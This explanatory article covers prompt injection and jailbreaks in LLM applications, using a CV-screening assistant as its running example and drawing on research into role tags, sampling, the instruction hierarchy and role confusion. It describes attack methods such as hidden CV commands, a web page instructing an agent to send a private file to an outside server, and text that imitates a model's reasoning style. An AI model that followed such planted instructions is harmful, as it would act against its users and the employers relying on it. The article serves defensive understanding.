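# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in LLM applications: how text generation shapes the defence

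## How an LLM application produces its output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, one small unit at a time, how likely each possible continuation is. An LLM application is software that builds prompts, the texts that the model continues, and uses what the model returns. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Other applications summarise email, write code or sort job applications, and many can also take actions such as searching a database or sending a message.

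Prompt injection and jailbreaks both attack LLM applications through text. In a prompt injection, planted text overrides the instructions of the application or its user. In a jailbreak, an attacker gets the model to produce output that its safety training or safeguards should prevent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, lists prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications.

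David C uses a system for recruiters to illustrate the problem. In a more detailed version of this example, an assistant reads CVs, scores each one from 1 to 10 against a job description, and can send email. A recruiter hiring an accountant uploads a CV and asks the assistant to score it and send an interview invitation if the score is 7 or higher.

Some job candidates try to sway LLM-based screening systems with text hidden in their CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the injected passages contained no instructions, only content such as invisible lists of skills, so at most roughly one CV in a thousand contained a hidden command. The researchers counted the injections with their own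 detectors, which they checked by hand on a small sample.

### Assembling the prompt

Three people wrote the text that the recruiter's assistant will pass to the model. The developer wrote the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how to score, and when it may send email. The recruiter typed the request. The candidate wrote the CV, which is untrusted because nobody authorised the candidate to instruct the application.

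The CV arrives as a PDF, so a program first has to extract the text. It extracts words regardless of their appearance, including those in tiny type or the same colour as the page, so the model may receive sentences that the recruiter cannot see. To detect such text, one of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built compares an image of the page with the extracted text and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text.

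The application then joins the three texts and labels them with role tags, which show whether text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. OpenAI (2025) documents one such scheme, the Harmony format, for its gpt-oss models. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header that names the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. Harmony has five roles: system for basic settings, developer for what most people call the system prompt, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for results from other software. Other models use other tags. The application, not the model, decides which text gets which tag. According to the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, the application always sets the role and the model generates the content.

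The recruiter's request goes under the user tag. If the application pastes the CV into that request, the CV carries the user tag too, but if the model has to request the file through a tool, the CV comes back under the tool tag. The tag matters because Harmony has an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources for cases where their instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. A pasted CV therefore has higher priority than the same CV fetched through a tool.

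The application ends the text with the opening tag of an assistant message. Without this tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation.

### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts the assembled text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Role tags also become numbers, using entries reserved for them in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tags as "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse". In Harmony, number 200006 opens a message and 200007 closes it.

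The model receives its context as a single sequence of numbers. The candidate's tokens are in the same sequence as the developer's, separated by a few reserved numbers. Hugging Face says of chat models in general that a conversation "is still just a sequence of tokens".

Software can at least stop a document's text from producing the reserved numbers. If a CV contains the characters of a role tag, the tokenizer can encode them as ordinary text, so that the reserved number never enters the row. A common setting does this, but in 15 of the 19 model versions covered by *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), it missed between 5 and 13 of the tokens that structure tool use. A developer who turns the setting on still has to check what it covers for the model in use.

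### Computing the next token

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the arithmetic that follows. The model turns the context into a list of numbers, or vector, for each position. The vector at the last position, *h*, determines the next token. An operation called attention lets *h* draw on everything earlier. It compares the last position with each of the others, turns the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at each position. A real model does this many times, across many layers. The developer's rules, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV all feed into the same *h*.

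The model then gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is a vector, and *b<sub>i</sub>* a number, that the model acquired for that token in training. The scores can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. With *K* tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of token *i* is

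$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Many applications adjust this with a setting called temperature, *T*, which divides every score before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant is about to write to the candidate and only two tokens are possible. One begins a polite rejection and has score 2; the other begins an invitation and has score 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the rejection gets 73% and the invitation 27%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, the exponentials become 54.60 and 7.39, and the split is 88% to 12%. A temperature above 1 brings the two probabilities closer together, so at temperature 2 the split is 62% to 38%.

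With two tokens, only the gap between their scores affects the probabilities, and any text in the context can change that gap. If a sentence in the CV raises the invitation's score from 1 to 3, the invitation's probability becomes 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature gives no protection here, because it favours the token with the higher score, regardless of whose text raised that score.

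The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and separate software called the decoder picks one. The decoder can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling would pick a token with a 12% probability about once in eight draws. Two common variants of sampling exclude unlikely tokens first. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

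Greedy decoding, which is what a temperature of zero usually means in practice, does not make an application fully repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal explain that providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the scores slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Developers cannot always control the sampling settings either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to the Claude Haiku 5.5 model that set temperature, top-k or top-p can return an error. One sensible answer from the recruiter's assistant to a suspicious CV therefore shows little about how it will respond to the same CV again.

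### Repeating the step

The decoder appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a new set of probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end token or the output reaches a length limit. Each token therefore affects the probabilities of those that follow, so if the output starts like an invitation, it will likely continue as one.

The number of possible outputs grows very fast with length, so nobody can list and approve in advance everything an application might write. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different sequences of 20 tokens.

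Many current models also generate reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers cannot turn this off on that model. A model generates its reasoning token by token in the same loop as the answer, and the reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer. If a line in the CV has biased the reasoning, that bias then affects the score.

Software can also limit which tokens the decoder can choose. The recruiter's application needs the score in a fixed data format so that the next program can read it. The developer can describe that format in the prompt, but OpenAI cautions that a description only influences the model and that a developer who wants a guarantee must enforce the format during sampling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) outlines a technique for this called grammar-constrained decoding. At every step,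 the software rules out all tokens that would break the format, and the decoder chooses among the rest. The recruiter is then sure to get a whole number from 1 to 10, but the technique doesn't ensure that the CV deserves that score.

### From output to action

So far the assistant has only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". To let the assistant send email, the developer describes an email tool in the prompt, giving its name and the fields it needs, such as address, subject and body. When an email is the likely next step, the model generates a structured request, known as a tool call, with those fields filled in. Ordinary software recognises the request and carries it out.

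The software then appends the result, such as confirmation that the message was sent, and runs the model again on the whole conversation. This cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. An agent is an application in which the model chooses actions and receives their results in this way. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as an inner loop that adds tokens and an outer loop that takes actions.

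Their toy example is a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, each of which begins a different action. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks a question 14% and denies the request 2%. An unlikely draw here changes what happens to a customer, whereas in a chat it may change only the wording.

The outer loop also gives untrusted text a second way into the context. If the candidate replies to the invitation and the assistant fetches the reply, the reply enters the context as a tool result and influences every token the model generates afterwards, including those of the next tool call.

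### How training shapes the probabilities

The model computes the scores from its parameters, which include the vectors *w<sub>i</sub>*. Training adjusts the parameters, and they then stay fixed while the application runs. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher score. A model at this stage only continues text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recalls that it might follow a simple sum with another sum instead of the answer. Users worked around this by typing labels for the two speakers in a conversation into the prompt. Providers later replaced these labels with formal role tags that their own software inserts.

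Instruction training continues training the pretrained model on conversations marked with role tags. The model learns to score the tokens of an answer higher than those of another question when they follow a question and an opening assistant tag. Developers teach the instruction hierarchy the same way, using examples in which the model follows the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. Refusal training adds examples in which the model declines harmful requests, which raises the scores of tokens that begin a refusal.

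All these stages work on the same scores, and none adds a separate component that checks who may request what. A trained refusal is a very probable continuation, and so is obedience to the system prompt. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the role of a text largely from its style, even when its role tag contradicts it.

### Enforced and learned boundaries

An enforced boundary is a rule in ordinary software that applies no matter what tokens the model produces. A learned boundary exists only as a pattern in the model's probabilities. It may hold in nearly every case, but nothing guarantees that it will hold for text unlike the training text. Most stages of the pipeline have both kinds.

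| Stage | What software can enforce | What depends on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Role tags | Which tag each piece of text gets | How far the tag affects the output |
| Conflicting instructions | Nothing inside the prompt | Whether the higher-ranking source prevails |
| Output format | That the score is a whole number from 1 to 10 | Whether the score is fair |
| Email | Which addresses the tool accepts | Whether the model requests an email, and its wording |
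| Harmful requests | That a flagged request gets no answer | Whether the model refuses, and what a classifier flags |

LLM applications differ most from older software in the second row. David C draws the contrast with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Attackers have slipped commands into data fields on websites for decades, but a parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the data apart, so that the database never executes the data. A prompt has no such separation, because for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The Chain of Command, the hierarchy in OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, assigns an authority level to each instruction. The model is supposed to prioritise instructions accordingly, but this boundary is learned, however precisely OpenAI words it.

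In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule in its service for hosted agents that lets the tool for opening web pages accept only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. The tool returns an error for an address that appears only in the model's own output, which makes it harder to smuggle data out inside a web address. The rule holds even if planted text has completely misled the model. It is narrow, however, because according to Anthropic the tool still accepts an address on a page it opened earlier.

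The last row of the table is a mixed case. A classifier is a separate model, or a small added component, that labels text or internal states as harmful or harmless. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 runs with several, and when one leads to a refusal, the application receives a refusal code instead of an answer. Software enforces the stop, but the judgement that triggers it is learned and can mistake harmless content for harmful or the reverse.

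### Does a defender need to know all this?

A common claim is that nobody can defend an LLM application without first understanding how it generates text. David C comes close to this claim, saying that the most important step in design is to understand that the model is "inherently confusable". The supporting evidence is an observation from practice that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, and may then trust a mitigation that does not do what they expect.

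That supports a modest version of the claim. A defender has to know that everything in the context can shift the output and that role tags don't isolate any of it. This takes a few minutes to learn and requires no formula. David C's main recommendation is to use safeguards that contain no LLM to constrain what the system can do. For example, a developer who knows nothing about temperature could allow the recruiter's assistant to write only to the address in the candidate's file.

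According to the stronger version, the details matter too, and a defender who does not know how tags, sampling and token order affect the output will choose the wrong defences or misjudge the right ones. For that to be true, the details would have to explain failures that the modest version does not, or lead to better defences.

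## Telling a prompt injection from a jailbreak

It would be a prompt injection if a hidden command in a CV made the recruiter's assistant invite an unqualified candidate. It would be a jailbreak if the recruiter got the assistant to draft an abusive rejection letter, which the model's safety training should have made it refuse.

A defender can classify an incident by asking who wrote the hostile text, whose instructions it overrode, who was harmed, and who can fix the fault. On Monday, the candidate wrote the text, which overrode the recruiter's instructions. The employer wasted an interview, and a better candidate may have lost a place. The developer can limit the damage, for example by requiring the recruiter to approve every invitation. On Thursday, the recruiter wrote the text, which overcame the provider's safety training of the model. The rejected candidate suffered the harm. The provider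 can improve the refusal training, though the developer could also add a classifier that checks letters before they go out.

The most useful of these questions is whose instructions the text overrode. The answers to the others are only clues, because users write injections as well as jailbreaks, and both attacks can cause the same harm.

### How the terms arose

Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking language models, gives a short history of prompt injection in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*. The company Preamble discovered prompt injection independently but did not publicise it at first. Riley Goodside made it widely known in September 2022 with examples for OpenAI's GPT-3. He asked the model to translate a text from English to French, and the model followed a command contained in the text. It still did so after he added a warning that the text might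 contain such tricks.

Within a day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". His series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) also describes a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released that month. The bot used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and members of the public soon got it to reveal its instructions and announce that a US senator was the Zodiac Killer. In all these cases, the attacker typed the text directly into the application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks where the text arrives in material the application reads.

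Willison (2024) returned to the subject because people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In this later account, prompt injection targets applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into models. An attack is therefore not a prompt injection if the application did not join trusted and untrusted text.

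The test can only rule out an injection, because almost every chatbot joins the user's message to a system prompt, so almost every chatbot jailbreak also involves joined text. On Thursday, the application joined the recruiter's words to the developer's system prompt, but the abusive letter didn't override anything in that prompt unless the developer had written a rule about tone.

"Trusted" is also relative. The developer's system prompt should override the recruiter's request, which should override anything in the CV.

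### A formal definition

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge"), give a formal version as part of PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections. They write the context as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the data, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as content. An attacker writes a text *x* and places it in *u* (direct injection) or in one of the segments of *d* (indirect injection), aiming to have the model treat *x* as an instruction with high authority. In Monday's incident, *s* contains the developer's rules, *u* the recruiter's request and *d* the CV, while *x* is the hidden command.

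The attacker has an objective *O*, here an invitation. The model generates a response *R* from the altered context, 𝒯(*C*, *x*), and a judge decides whether *R* achieves *O* in violation of the application's policy. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the judge rules in the attacker's favour, the best the attacker can do is

$$p^{*} = \max_{x \in V^k} p(x)$$

where *V<sup>k</sup>* is the set of all texts of *k* tokens from the vocabulary *V*. Nobody can find this maximum by trying every text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> texts of 50 tokens.

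Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. They define an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions in *s* or *u*. An attack on a model with neither therefore cannot be an injection, however the attacker phrases it. One attack can meet both definitions because they rest on different properties.

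The same paper summarises several vendors' documents as a ranking of authority. The model trainer's absolute rules come first, then the provider's, the developer's and the user's instructions. Web pages, tool results and uploaded files have no authority. Jailbreaks try to override the trainer's absolute rules, whereas injections make the model follow a lower-ranked source over a higher one among the remaining levels. The ranking is not a standard, and vendors disagree about some of its levels, such as the model's own earlier messages.

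If a recruiter pastes a CV containing a hidden command into a request, the injection is indirect, even though the command sits in a message tagged "user". The recruiter did not write the command, and Damianakis and Psounis give text quoted inside a user's message no authority. David C likewise calls an injection indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the system. An investigator who relied on the role tags in a log would blame the recruiter.

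### Five harmless cases

The pirate poem, the gerbil and the question about server processes below come from Willison. The bookshop adapts an example from Learn Prompting.

| Incident | Who wrote the text | What it overrode | Who bears the cost | Who can repair it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A translation tool writes a pirate poem | The user | The developer's instruction to translate | Hardly anyone | The developer | Direct injection |
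| A help chatbot answers as a gerbil | The author of a software manual, by accident | The developer's instructions | The user, who gets a silly answer | The developer | Indirect injection, without an attacker |
| A model with no system prompt tells a crude joke that it normally refuses to tell | The user | The provider's safety training | The provider, if the joke circulates | The provider | Jailbreak |
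| A bookshop's assistant tells the same joke instead of recommending a book | The user | The developer's instructions and the provider's safety training | The bookshop | The developer and the provider | Both |
| A model refuses to explain how to kill processes on a server | The user, innocently | Nothing | The user, who gets no help | The provider | Neither |

The gerbil appeared in a demonstration of retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The documents were the manual for Willison's software, and the question was about the meaning of life. The manual didn't cover that, but this kind of search always returns the closest match. Here the search returned an example from the release notes of a user asking a model to play a witty gerbil, and the chatbot played one.

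Willison calls this an accidental injection. It would not count as an injection under the definition in PIAtlas, because there was no attacker. The fault is the same either way, and a defender who sees it should assume an attacker could exploit it. The fault can appear even without a document search. Willison quotes a comment by an OpenAI employee that an earlier speech model often answered "Rome" when asked to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy.

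The two cases with the crude joke differ only in whether the model has the bookshop's instructions. If the provider improves the refusal training, the model may refuse to tell the joke in both cases, but a visitor could still get the bookshop's assistant to write pirate poems. If the developer gets the assistant to stick to books, the model without a system prompt will still tell the joke.

The distinction is less clear when a safeguard consists only of text in the system prompt. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's connection to the image generator DALL-E 3, which relied on written restrictions on what images to make. A user who overrides such a restriction has carried out an injection and bypassed a safeguard. Damianakis and Psounis would not call this a jailbreak, because they reserve the word for attacks on safety training, but it is one under a definition that includes bypassing any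 safeguard on the model's output.

### Nested, separate or overlapping

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. OWASP (2026) published its current list of risks for LLM applications on 3 August. The list defines prompt injection as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, says OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety rules. The security company Pillar Security finds a similar grouping in OWASP's 2025 list and in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

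This grouping suits a checklist for developers because it gives them one entry for hostile input, and they can plan for an attack without first deciding what to call it. However, the definition is so broad that it would cover the invisible lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in CVs, which are meant to raise a score without giving the model any instruction. PIAtlas would exclude these lists because its definition requires text that the model treats as an instruction.

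Using one label for both attacks can also lead people to buy the wrong product. Willison warns that a product sold as a "prompt injection" detector may have been trained only on jailbreak attempts. It might then block a request for dangerous information but miss an email with instructions to forward sales figures to a stranger. A request to forward sales figures is ordinary, and only the context shows that the sender had no right to make it. A buyer therefore has to ask which attacks the seller used in training and testing.

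*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants: to disrupt a service, to make it produce wrong results, to obtain private information, or to get around restrictions on its output. NIST describes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and lists indirect prompt injection separately. It also mentions attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt, so an attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

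Sorting attacks by objective helps an organisation decide what it most needs to protect. It is less helpful for finding the fault that an attack exploits, because one technique can serve several objectives and so appear in several categories. For example, one injection may leak a CV and another may send a false invitation, but both depend on the model following instructions in text that it should only read.

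Schulhoff used to see jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, but changed position after a discussion on X that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake. Learn Prompting now defines an injection as overriding the developer's instructions, and a jailbreak as targeting a model that has no such instructions. This distinction makes it clear whether the developer or the provider should act. But it doesn't properly cover the bookshop's crude joke, which defeats the provider's training through an application that does have developer instructions.

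That case is easier to handle if the categories can overlap, as they do in PIAtlas and as Willison allowed in 2024. An incident log can have one field for "overrode the application's or user's instructions" and another for "produced content that the model should refuse", and an investigator can tick either, both or neither. The extra field takes little effort to fill in and helps show whether the developer, the provider or both have work to do.

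Labels also affect statistics. For the 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, according to Respan. Incident data determined a quarter of each risk's ranking, and a vote by practitioners determined the rest. Prompt injection ranked first overall but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says fewer successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. Labelling could also lower the count, since someone may record an injection that leaked customer data as a data leak. The low count is therefore weak evidence that injections are rare.

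Damianakis and Psounis found more than twenty public datasets that describe prompt injection in incompatible vocabularies. Their own collection excludes lists of harmful requests with no system prompt, because such requests have no instructions to override. Two defences with the same score against "prompt injection" may therefore have been tested on quite different attacks.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

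Willison chose the word "injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. A website might look up a customer by joining a fixed database command to whatever name a visitor types. If the visitor adds a command to the name, the database receives a single string and may carry out both commands, perhaps deleting the customer table. LLM applications also join trusted instructions to untrusted text. NIST draws the same parallel and traces many of these applications' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

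Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the customer's name and passes the name to the database separately. If the name contains a command, the database treats it as text to search for and finds no matching customer.

In 2022, Willison hoped language models would get something similar, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, but it still followed commands in the input. By April 2023, he thought parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build with language models as they were then designed.

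Separate fields aren't enough because the application joins their contents into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them. A database, by contrast, keeps the name separate from the command even while it executes the query.

SQL also has a formal grammar, which distinguishes commands from values. Willison quotes the programmer Glyph, who points out that the established fixes correct syntax errors, and that a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. A sentence in a CV such as "please contact my former manager" may be an instruction to the assistant or information for the recruiter, and you can't tell which from the punctuation.

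The developer also cannot stop the CV from influencing the model, because an assistant that scores CVs has to base its output on their content. A database, by contrast, can look up a name without acting on its meaning. A defence must let the candidate's experience change the score but prevent the candidate's commands from changing it, even though both reach the model as words in the same document.

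David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. The comparison is right about the cause, since both attacks exploit joined text, but it encourages developers to expect a fix for prompt injection that they don't have.

This mistake supports the modest version of the claim that defenders must understand generation, but not the stronger version, because it doesn't involve sampling or probability calculations.

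### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The candidate in Monday's incident could not send email from the employer's account, but the assistant could, and the hidden command got it to do so.

Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check who is behind each request and what that person is allowed to do. A language model cannot make this check reliably, because the attacker helped write the context that the model must use to work out who is asking. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects some risk to remain.

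The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the assistant's privileges. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. The translation tool has no useful privileges, so the attacker only gets a pirate poem. An assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages has the same fault, but a stranger's email could make it forward private documents.

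The comparison fits jailbreaks less well. On Thursday, the recruiter acted on their own authority, since recruiters may write to candidates anyway. Restricting the email tool would have contained Monday's attack but made little difference on Thursday, because the recruiter could have copied the letter and sent it by hand.

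## Why models follow instructions planted in data

The model may have followed the hidden command in Monday's CV because it treated the command as though the recruiter had typed it, which would be misperception. Or it may have registered the command as part of the CV and carried it out anyway, which would be misplaced obedience. "Perception" is shorthand for information inside the model about where a piece of text came from.

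The recruiter sees the same unwanted invitation in either case, but the fixes differ. Misperception calls for a model that tracks sources better. That would do little against misplaced obedience, because the model already has the source information and training would have to change how it uses it.

### What the outputs show

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They describe a model *g* as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*. The separation score compares what the model does when *x* sits in the data with what it does when *x* sits among the instructions:

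$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

*D* measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities, and 𝔼 is the average over many examples. If the position of *x* doesn't affect a model's output, the probabilities are the same both times and the model scores zero.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose extra requests whose one-word answers would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra request asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the extra request.

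The practical score counts only the requests that the model answers when they are among the instructions. It is the share of those requests that the model does not answer when they are in the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 requests placed among the instructions, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It does not answer the other 20, so its score is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

On a dataset of 9,160 such items, nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13% and 73%. Gemma-2B scored highest, but it answered only 37% of the requests even when they were among the instructions. The researchers suspect that small models score well partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

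GPT-4 scored 21% at first, then 95% with a prompt that marked which text was the task and which was data, and told it never to follow instructions in the data. GPT-4 had also helped generate the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. Even at 95%, it answered roughly 400 requests that it should have ignored, none of which came from an attacker.

These scores probably make models look worse than they are. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and training teaches models to do what users ask. A request in a tool result might have had less effect.

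In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction hierarchy by giving six models from 2024 two incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences in the system prompt and fewer than five in the user's message. When given only one demand, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

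Part of the explanation is habit. When nothing indicated which demand had priority, all six models followed the demand for lower case more often than the one for capitals, and the demand for at least ten sentences more often than the one for fewer than five. But the models could also apply a stated priority. When the researchers labelled the two demands and said which came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of following the higher-priority demand rose from 20% to 77%. The statement worked about as well in the user's message as in the system prompt, so the wording had more effect than the role tag.

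The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 16% of its responses, and in half of those it then followed the user's demand. That looks like misplaced obedience, although a model can detect that two demands clash without identifying which one should prevail. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it followed the user's demand less than 1% of the time, but about half the time it met neither demand.

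A model may follow an instruction planted in data because it misidentifies the instruction as the user's, or it may identify the source correctly and comply anyway. Both cases produce the same text, so outputs alone can't distinguish them.

### Competing demands inside one model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B using an enlarged version of Geng and colleagues' test. The method splits the first output token's score into contributions from earlier tokens. If one demand raises the score and the other lowers it, the two conflict over that token.

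The demands competed in 26% of the prompts that set the system against the user, and the system's demand prevailed in only 11% of those cases. (The paper describes the 11% as a share of all prompts, but that cannot be right given the other figures.) When Zeng put both demands in the user's message and attributed one to a majority and the other to a minority, the majority's demand prevailed in 72% of the cases where the two competed.

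Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between system and user but doesn't consistently resolve them in the system's favour. This is weak evidence of misplaced obedience, because opposing demands tend to push a token's score in opposite directions whoever made them. The result doesn't show that the model registered which demand came from the higher-ranking source. It also covers only the first token generated by one fairly small model.

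### Measuring the role that a model assigns

Ye and colleagues tried to measure perception directly, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. At each token *t*, the model holds a vector *h<sub>t</sub>*. The probe has a vector *v<sub>r</sub>* and a number *c<sub>r</sub>* for each role *r*, and turns them into a probability:

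$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{v_r \cdot h_t + c_r}}{\sum_{q} e^{v_q \cdot h_t + c_q}}$$

The sum runs over all the roles *q*. The model uses the same arithmetic to produce the next token, but over the vocabulary instead of a handful of roles. A probe this simple can't do much computation, so it succeeds only if the model already represents the role fairly directly.

In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on such conversations might learn to recognise questions and requests and ignore the tag. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage under the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could identify the role only from the tag's effect. The researchers also added filler text so that the probe could not use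 a passage's position as a clue.

The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations, starting with one about growing tomatoes. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had written reasoning before each answer. With the correct tags, the probe gave this text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation under a user tag.

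This was surprising because the probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to text that merely sounded like reasoning. The model must therefore represent the tag and the style in much the same way. Ye and colleagues call the resulting error role confusion, in which the model treats text that imitates a role as if it had that role.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. The researchers measured users' messages under the correct tag and then under a tool tag, as if the text had come from a web page or a file.

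| Model | User probability under user tag | User probability under tool tag | Tool probability under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag to a tool tag lowered the user probability by only 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76% and 88%. If the tag determined this probability, it would have fallen close to zero.

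So if a sentence in a CV reads like a recruiter's request, the model behind the recruiter's assistant may represent it internally much as it would a real request, even if the application fetched the CV through a tool and tagged it correctly.

The probes show that style can overwhelm the signal that a tag normally produces, but the model might still keep a record of the tag in a form that these probes don't detect. If it does, some of what looks like misperception could be a failure to use information that the model has.

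### Confusion and successful attacks

Role confusion would matter little to a defender if it had no connection with attacks. Ye and colleagues tested the connection in two ways.

In one experiment, the attack text imitated the way the target model writes when it reasons. When another model rewrote the text in a different style but kept its argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Weakening the argument while keeping the style made hardly any difference, with a success rate of 60% compared with 63%.

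The probe readings changed along with the success rate. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitated text had an average reasoning probability of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's own reasoning. After the rewrite, the imitated text's average was 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest.

The other experiment is closer to Monday's incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers placed the same command in 212 framings, some of which made a claim about where it came from. They measured how user-like the model's internal state was at the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

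The probe reading still predicted an attack's success when the researchers ran a regression that controlled for the source each framing claimed. They ran this check because some framings might make better attacks and also happen to have high readings. They estimate that raising the user probability by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

The same approach partly explained Geng and colleagues' results. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b relies heavily on position to identify system text. The probe classified untagged text at the very start of the context as system text, but assigned a system probability of only 5% to a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in. Even when the system prompt came first, the probability fell quickly as the prompt went on.

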